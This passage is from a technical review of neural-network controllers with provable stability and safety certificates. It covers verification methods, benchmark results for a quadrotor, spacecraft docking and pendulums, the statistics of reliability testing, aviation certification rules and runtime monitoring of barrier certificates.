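Kong and colleagues use this method for stochastic differential equations, which describe motion under continuous random noise. Their certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least β at every unsafe state. Its expected rate of change is negative everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set. The expected value of V therefore never rises above 1 before the system reaches one of those sets, so the probability of reaching the unsafe set first is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system has at least a 95% probability of reaching the goal safely.

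With noise, the condition includes second derivatives of V, so V needs a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. During training, the program regularly splits the boxes with the worst bounds and merges neighbouring boxes that pass by a wide margin. Kong and colleagues proved that if a certificate strictly satisfies the conditions, its loss approaches zero as the boxes shrink. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a certificate.

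| Task | State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate only, geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Certificate only, geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Certificate only, geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Certificate only, geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Controller and certificate, inverted pendulum | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
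| Controller and certificate, Lorenz system | 3 | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
| Controller and certificate, tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

Each result proves a probability of at least 95%. The five-dimensional system is simple, with linear average motion and no controller to train. The largest system with a learned controller had three dimensions. An earlier method that trains on samples and verifies afterwards ran out of memory on the three-dimensional Brownian system. On a pendulum with a fixed controller, the earlier method used five times as many boxes but was faster, taking 129 seconds compared with 423.

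### A quadrotor with ten state variables

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a contraction metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop GPU. They trained on a region that covers positions within 10 of the origin in each direction, speeds up to 5 along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. They started with the region scaled down to 1% of its full width and added another percentage point each time the loss reached zero.

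They needed only 100 boxes, whereas a grid with ten divisions per coordinate would have ten billion. They split only roll and pitch, which, along with thrust, are the only variables that enter the quadrotor's equations nonlinearly. Training on the bounds, unlike training on samples, also favours networks that have tight bounds on large boxes.

They also rewrote the contraction condition to reduce the dependency problem. With one state variable, the metric is θ², and for one choice of convergence rate the condition requires

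2θ²J + 2θθ-dot + θ² ≤ 0,

where J is the slope of the closed loop's velocity and θ-dot is the rate of change of θ. The left side equals 2θ(θ-dot + θ(J + 0.5)). Suppose θ lies in [0.5, 1], θ-dot in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 1.5 for the sum and 0 for the product, so only the product form proves the condition.

The result shows that neighbouring motions approach each other while they stay in the region, but not that they stay there, so it does not establish a region of attraction. In simulations, some motions left the region and came back. The controller can track a planned trajectory with a guarantee if there is enough room around it. By the simplest estimate, the starting distance from the planned trajectory must be at most about a seventh of the distance from that trajectory to the region's boundary. For a quadrotor hovering level at the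 centre, roll and pitch reach their limits at 0.39 radians, so the starting state must be within about 0.055 of the plan. A more exact calculation of distances in the metric might allow a larger starting distance. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave input limits and a proof that motions stay in the region to future work.

### Networks designed for proof

Some conditions can be met by the design of the network, which leaves less to train and prove. Li and colleagues write the controller as

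u(x) = k · tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + atanh(u*/k)),

where N is a network, x* is the target, u* is the input that holds the system there, and k is the input limit. Whatever the weights, the controller outputs exactly u* at the target and never exceeds k.

They found that the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* lacked this property in one task. A vehicle has to keep steering to follow a circular path, but the code forced the steering input to zero at the target. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the vehicle could not converge to it.

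*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* makes the bounds easier to compute. Both networks have layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, apart from a fixed overall factor γ. This bounds the slope of V by γ, and with smooth activations it also gives the bounds on second and third derivatives that the verifier's Taylor expansions need. The bound on the second derivatives grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers, but in ordinary networks it grows much faster. The networks are still trained on samples, and the formal proof is done after training.

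The proofs cover disturbances up to a known size, so they show that the system ends up near the target, not that it converges to it. The table gives results for a V with one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

| System | State variables | Time to prove the decrease condition | Share of the box certified | Share certified with LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 72% | 23% |
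| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 1.9 seconds | 62% | 51% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 seconds | 40% | 0.1% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 seconds | 5.4% | 0.2% |

Verifying the same condition took 8.4 minutes for a planar quadrotor with six state variables and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. dReal did not finish verifying either system, or the cart-pole, within time limits of 4 to 12 hours.

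The proofs for the cart-pole, the quadrotor and the arm may have a gap. The verifier accepts a condition once it has located the worst value to within a tolerance of 0.000001, even if that value might be slightly on the wrong side of zero. For the quadrotor, the decrease required at the edge of the excluded ball is only 0.00000012, so a run that stopped under this rule would not rule out a very slow increase in V. The required decrease is also below the tolerance for the cart-pole and the arm. For the three smaller systems, it is at least 200 times the tolerance.

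### What provability costs

The biggest drawback is the small size of the proven region. The cart-pole region proven with Lipschitz networks has a volume of about 0.5, compared with 306 for two-stage training, although its proof took seconds instead of 21 hours. This comparison is only rough because the two cart-poles have different masses and input limits. In a more controlled comparison on Preciado's generator model, doubling the width of the region with everything else fixed reduced the number of proven metrics from 20 of 20 to none.

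Training on bounds does not necessarily make regions smaller. Li and colleagues also ran two earlier methods on six two-dimensional tasks. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* trains on counterexamples, while *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* trains on bounds. Bound training gave the larger average region in four of the six tasks, but its success rate was lower in three tasks and the same in the other three.

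A simpler network can certify nearly as large a region. Limiting a network's slope makes it less expressive, according to the study of Lipschitz networks. But in that study, giving V three hidden layers instead of one raised the certified share of the cart-pole's box only from 5.36% to 5.43%, and the proof took six times as long. For the pendulum, the share rose from 72% to 75%. Some cases may not need a network at all. Preciado found a constant matrix that proves contraction on the main polynomial test system, and another that works for the smallest generator region.

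Training takes less time in low dimensions. In two-stage training, the counterexample stage took a few minutes for the two-dimensional systems but more than three hours for the planar quadrotor, about two thirds of the total. When training uses bounds, the training time includes the proof, so the 32 hours for the five-dimensional system should be compared with the combined training and verification time of methods that verify separately.

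Only the study of Lipschitz networks compares control performance in detail. The researchers measured control effort (the squared input summed over time) and settling time from 200 starting states on the edge of each certified region. Compared with LQR, their controller used 28% less effort on the pendulum but 25% more on the cart-pole. It settled faster than LQR in four of the five systems with a full comparison, and took slightly longer on the robot arm. The 2019 method settled faster on the pendulum, in 8.5 seconds instead of 9.7, but used more effort.

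These figures show no consistent loss of performance, but LQR and the 2019 method are weak baselines for measuring how requiring a proof affects performance. A direct measurement would compare the proven controller with a similar network trained only for performance, and none of these studies does so. Kong and colleagues report that their controllers reached the goal safely in every simulation, while the proof guarantees a probability of at least 95%. This shows that the bound is conservative, but it doesn't show whether an unconstrained controller would have reached the goal sooner or with less effort.

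## Choosing between more samples and a proof in safety-critical control

An engineer who has trained a controller and a certificate can then check the certificate on more samples, prove it formally, or add a monitor that checks it while the system runs. The effort each option takes depends on different factors.

| Method | More state variables | Larger network | Thinner margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
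| Random samples | Same number of samples | Slower evaluation | Same number of samples | Limit on the violating fraction |
| Grid with a known Lipschitz constant | Exponentially more points | More points if the network is steeper | More points | Proof |
| SMT solver | Exponentially more boxes in the worst case | Much slower, especially with depth | More boxes | Proof or counterexample |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | Exponentially more boxes in the worst case | Moderately slower | More boxes | Proof or counterexample |
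| Runtime monitor | One evaluation per step | Slower evaluation | No effect | Alarm when observations contradict the certificate |

If a system has six state variables and V-dot is below zero by the same small margin everywhere, halving that margin multiplies the number of grid points needed by 2⁶ = 64. With linear bounds, the number of boxes needed grows only by a factor of about 8, because the error of these bounds shrinks with the square of a box's width. This advantage depends on smoothness and disappears on boxes where a ReLU in V switches on or off.

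The solvers also need equations for the closed loop. According to Wang and colleagues, how to construct a safety certificate depends largely on whether a formula for the dynamics exists and how many state variables there are. When there is a formula and few variables, they recommend classical numerical methods, which come close to the largest possible safe set. They prefer learned certificates for systems with many variables, which are also the hardest to verify. For systems available only as a black box, they prefer trial-and-error learning.

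### How much testing a failure rate requires

Safety requirements usually limit how often a system may fail. For life-critical computer systems, the limit has historically been a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

If a system fails at a constant rate, the earlier limit on a violating fraction applies with hours of testing in place of samples. To conclude with confidence 1 − β that the rate is at most λ per hour, the engineer needs ln(1/β)/λ hours without a failure. For one failure in a billion hours, this gives:

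| Confidence | Failure-free hours | Years with one system | Years with 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 billion | 79,000 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.0 billion | 342,000 | 34 |
| 99% | 4.6 billion | 525,000 | 53 |

Butler and Finelli's own example is stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

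Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug was fixed and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Retraining on sampled counterexamples can run into the same problem, because the faults left after each repair may be rarer and harder to find.

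Redundancy is another possible shortcut, but how much it helps depends on how independently the programs fail. If three programs vote and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same samples could easily share faults too, because the samples missed the same regions for all of them.

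### Why a violating fraction is not a failure rate

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If every decision had the same independent chance of failing, one failure in a billion hours would correspond to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision. Limiting the violating fraction to that figure, with β set to one in a million, takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples with no violations. A computer that evaluates V-dot a billion times a second would finish in six days, which looks far better than half a million years.

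The conversion fails because the closed loop does not visit states independently or uniformly. In the running example with n = 10, the violating region fills about 10⁻¹⁶ of the box, so the six-day test would pass the certificate with a probability of about 95%. The actual failure rate depends on how the system is used:

- If it starts from a new random state every second, about 13 motions per billion hours end at the false equilibrium.
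- If it starts from a new random state every hour, the figure is about 0.004.
- If it always starts within 0.4 of the target, no motion ever reaches the faulty cube.

The violating fraction is the same in all three cases. A violation also may not cause a failure, because V may rise briefly on a motion that still converges. A broken sensor can cause a failure without any violation in the model.

### What a proof leaves open

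A proof covers a set of equations, and the physical system will not follow them exactly. The allowance for rounding also works for this error. If the true velocity differs from the model's by at most ε, the engineer has to prove

V-dot + ε|∇V| < 0.

As with rounding, the proof then shows convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the target. An error that vanishes at the target, such as a wrong friction coefficient, weakens the guarantee less.

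The hanging pendulum shows how much. Its proof assumed a friction coefficient of 1 and showed that V₀ = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² decreases within 1.6 of the target. Suppose the real coefficient may be as low as 0.8. The pendulum then loses speed more slowly, which adds up to 0.2ω to ω-dot and 0.2ω(θ + 2ω) to V₀-dot. At distance r from the target,

V₀-dot ≤ −0.57r² + 0.38r⁴,

which is negative for r up to 1.2. The pendulum still converges to the target, but from a smaller proven region. If the coefficient could be as low as 0.5, V₀ would rise at some states arbitrarily close to the target and the proof would fail, although a pendulum with any friction is stable. The engineer would need a different V.

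Computers also update the input at intervals, which a continuous-time proof leaves out. With x-dot = u, the controller u = −20x gives V-dot = −40V, a decrease 20 times as fast as with u = −x. But if the computer updates u ten times a second and holds it constant in between, the state moves from x to x − 0.1 · 20x = −x in 0.1 seconds and keeps oscillating across the target forever. With slower updates it diverges. Even with continuous updates, the same gain makes the system unstable if measurements arrive more than 0.079 seconds late.

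Sensor errors matter more when small changes in the measured state cause large changes in the control input. In the running example, the additional term changes by up to 20 per unit of distance, so an error of 0.01 in the measured state can change the input by 0.2.

### The case for testing the real system

Tests on the real system include the actual motor, sensors, delays and compiled network, even if nobody modeled them. Defenders of testing can fairly argue that a proof about the wrong equations offers no protection, and that only testing the real system reveals which equations are wrong.

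The arithmetic above limits what such tests can show directly, but they can check a proof's assumptions much more often than they produce an accident. Each time the system moves, the engineer can compare its measured velocity with the model's prediction. At 100 measurements a second, 100 hours of operation yield 36 million comparisons, and an error larger than ε is likely to show up well before it causes a crash. The comparisons are correlated and cover only the states the system visited, so they support the bound on ε without proving it.

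If the proof is correct, the system can fail only when one of the proof's assumptions fails, so it fails no more often than the assumptions do. The engineer still needs evidence of how often that happens. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that no feasible experiment can show that formal verification in general achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours, or that it does better than redundancy at that level, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

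### Docking a spacecraft

In a published benchmark, a learned controller steers one spacecraft to another. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) proved that their controllers for this task dock and stay safe, in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity, with the target spacecraft at the origin. The controlled craft has a mass of 12 kilograms and can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres to 0.2 at the target.

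They began by training controllers of several sizes with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and simulated each one 4,000 times.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Runs that stayed safe | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

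The networks easily learned to dock, but larger networks were not reliably safer. Even 4,000 runs without a failure would only show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability per run is below about 0.12%.

For the proof, Mandal and colleagues used one function V for both safety and docking:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the docking region with V at most 1, V falls by at least 0.0000001 in one step.

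A motion that starts with V at most 1 can therefore never reach an unsafe state. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever, and the craft must eventually reach the docking region. If V ranged from 1 down to −10, its value in the docking region, the conditions would allow the craft 110 million steps to get there, compared with about 50 in the simulations.

Fixing V in advance on the docking region and on the unsafe states made the proof easier. The condition on unsafe states then held by design, and the network had to represent V only on the states in between. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the network for V had two of 30 each, all with ReLU activations. Training followed the counterexample-guided loop described earlier, with Marabou as the verifier.

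The researchers made five attempts for each starting region, with a 12-hour limit. Without the fixed values, only one attempt succeeded, on the smallest region. With them, all five attempts succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis, taking about two hours on average. Two of the five succeeded for 3 metres, and none did for 4 or 5 metres.

Chaining controllers together covers a larger region. The controller for a larger region only has to bring the craft to a state where the previous controller's V is at most 1, and then hands over. A chain of five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis. Its total time was 5.7 hours, counting the fastest of five attempts at each stage, or 7.7 hours with the average time for the last stage. Rounding errors matter because the onboard computer has to evaluate the certificates to decide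 when to hand over. The required decrease in V is about as small as a single-precision rounding error near 1.

The model is a linear approximation of orbital motion in a plane. The proof covers the state at each time step but not in between, and it ignores errors in the sensors or thrusters. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), also proved docking with k-induction, which shows that if a property has held for k steps in a row, it must hold at the next one. Reachability analysis, which encloses all possible future states, gave no formal guarantee.

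### Proofs built around a known safe rule

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a rule that is already proven safe and show that the network follows it, so they do not need to learn a certificate. In their cruise-control example, a car may always brake at full force, but it may coast or choose another acceleration only if its distance and speed relative to the car in front satisfy a formula. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves that any controller that follows the rule and makes a decision at least every T seconds never hits the car in front. A network verifier then only has to check that single decisions follow the rule, and the result covers trips of any length. The update period T is part of the proven model, so the guarantee also covers the motion between decisions.

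The method has been applied to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In some scenarios it proved the networks safe for unlimited time, and in others it listed all the regions that contained counterexamples. It requires that someone has already found and proven a rule for the task.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) certifies a supervisor for a robot and leaves the learned motion unproven. The supervisor checks each proposed input and replaces it if it would lead to a collision or keep the robot from its goal. To construct a certified backup controller, the program divides the robot's positions and velocities into cells and computes every cell the robot might reach next. It treats external forces, discretisation, measurement errors and inaccurate motor torques as one disturbance of limited size, and allows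 for a limited error in the measured state. Kumar and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, where the guarantee holds only if the actual errors stay within those limits.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from design assurance level A, for catastrophic failures, down to level E. Many flight controllers that would benefit from a stability proof belong at the top of this scale, where regulators do not yet accept machine learning.

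Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the European and American approaches from the industry's perspective in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, initially excludes machine-learning components at levels A and B and accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples (supervised learning). Applicants must test performance on independent data that reflect real operation and give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. They can support that limit with a mix of tests and theory. EASA is still exploring runtime monitors and formal analysis of neural networks as acceptable evidence.

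Engineers assess tests of ordinary software by measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. This measure does not work for neural networks because a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its first example, a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network comes from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Its function is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a method of showing compliance for this function.

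The industry standard under development is similarly cautious. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers supervised learning up to level C, for networks that do not change after deployment. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition, so it does not cover controllers trained like those for spacecraft docking. A controller trained jointly with its certificate also has no labelled examples of correct control inputs, so it may not qualify as supervised learning. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the first edition in June 2026.

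In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to adapt them to each branch of aviation. EASA left more autonomous systems for later.

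Outside aviation, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Monitoring the certificate in use

An engineer who cannot obtain a proof can check the certificate against the motions that actually occur. Cao and colleagues do this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* for systems with random disturbances. Their barrier B is never negative and at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B.

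Random disturbances can make B rise on some steps even if the certificate is valid, so a single rise proves nothing. The monitor accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with a capital M of 1 and at each step stakes some of it on B rising:

M(next) = M · (1 + λ · (change in B)).

If B rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and λ is 4, the capital grows by 20%. The program sets λ from earlier changes in B, stops betting when the recent trend is downward, and keeps λ at or below 1/B so the capital cannot become negative.

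If the certificate is valid, no bet has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm in one run is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. The monitor does not need a model of the system.

The guarantee applies to each run separately. Over 1,000 runs with a valid certificate, there could be up to 50 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all the runs below 5%, the engineer would need to raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000, which delays detection.

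Cao and colleagues tested the monitor with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. For two valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. For two invalid ones, the alarm rate was above 5% for about 80% of the starting states. One had become invalid when they added a disturbance, and the other had been invalid since training.

An alarm does not mean that the system is about to become unsafe. With the added disturbance, 47% of the runs raised an alarm but none left the safe set. A system can also leave the safe set without raising an alarm. If B rises at every step from 0.1 to 1, the limit on λ keeps the capital from growing more than tenfold, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 20. Such an exit is weak evidence against the certificate, because the certificate allows an exit probability of up to 10% from that state.

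The researchers also monitored a robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained network, and stopped the arm after an alarm. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and external forces. Of 180 runs with faults, the arm left the permitted workspace in 83 without the monitor and in 19 with it. In some of those 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults.

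For this test, the alarm threshold was lowered early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold and the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Only 10 of the 180 runs completed the task with the monitor, compared with 12 without it, since stopping the arm does not complete its task.

Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter, which consists of a monitor, a fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. The fallback for a robot arm can usually be to stop, but an aircraft needs a different one because it cannot stop safely in flight. The filter keeps the system safe if the system starts in a set of states that it can never leave under the fallback controller, and if the filter rejects every input that would lead out of that set. An engineer who cannot verify a large network may be able to verify a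 simple fallback controller.

### A staged procedure

These methods work best in an order that rejects bad certificates early and leaves the slow tests for questions that nothing else can answer.

1. **Search for counterexamples.** Run random samples, gradient search and simulated trajectories, with extra samples near boundaries and in states that the closed loop visits often. Manganaris and colleagues classify such searches as falsification. A single counterexample here saves hours of verification.

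2. **Prove what is tractable.** Use the real update period and input limits in the model. Look for the largest model error ε for which the proof still succeeds, for example by bisection. If the whole condition is too hard, try a smaller region, a barrier without convergence, a chain of controllers or a fallback controller.

3. **Bound the model error.** Compare predicted and measured motion across the region, including heavy loads, worn parts and the longest delays. If the error exceeds the ε in the proof, improve the model or retrain for a larger margin, then repeat the proof.

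4. **Test the rest.** Run the compiled controller on the real hardware, from starting states that match its intended use, and concentrate on what the proof assumes. Claim only the failure rate that the test hours support. A thousand hours without a failure support a rate of about one in 330 hours, at 95% confidence.

5. **Monitor in use.** Check that the state stays in the proven region, that the model error stays below ε and that the certificate behaves as it should. Switch to the fallback while the system is still in a state from which the fallback is proven to work. If the recorded data lead to retraining, the new controller has to go through the procedure from the beginning.
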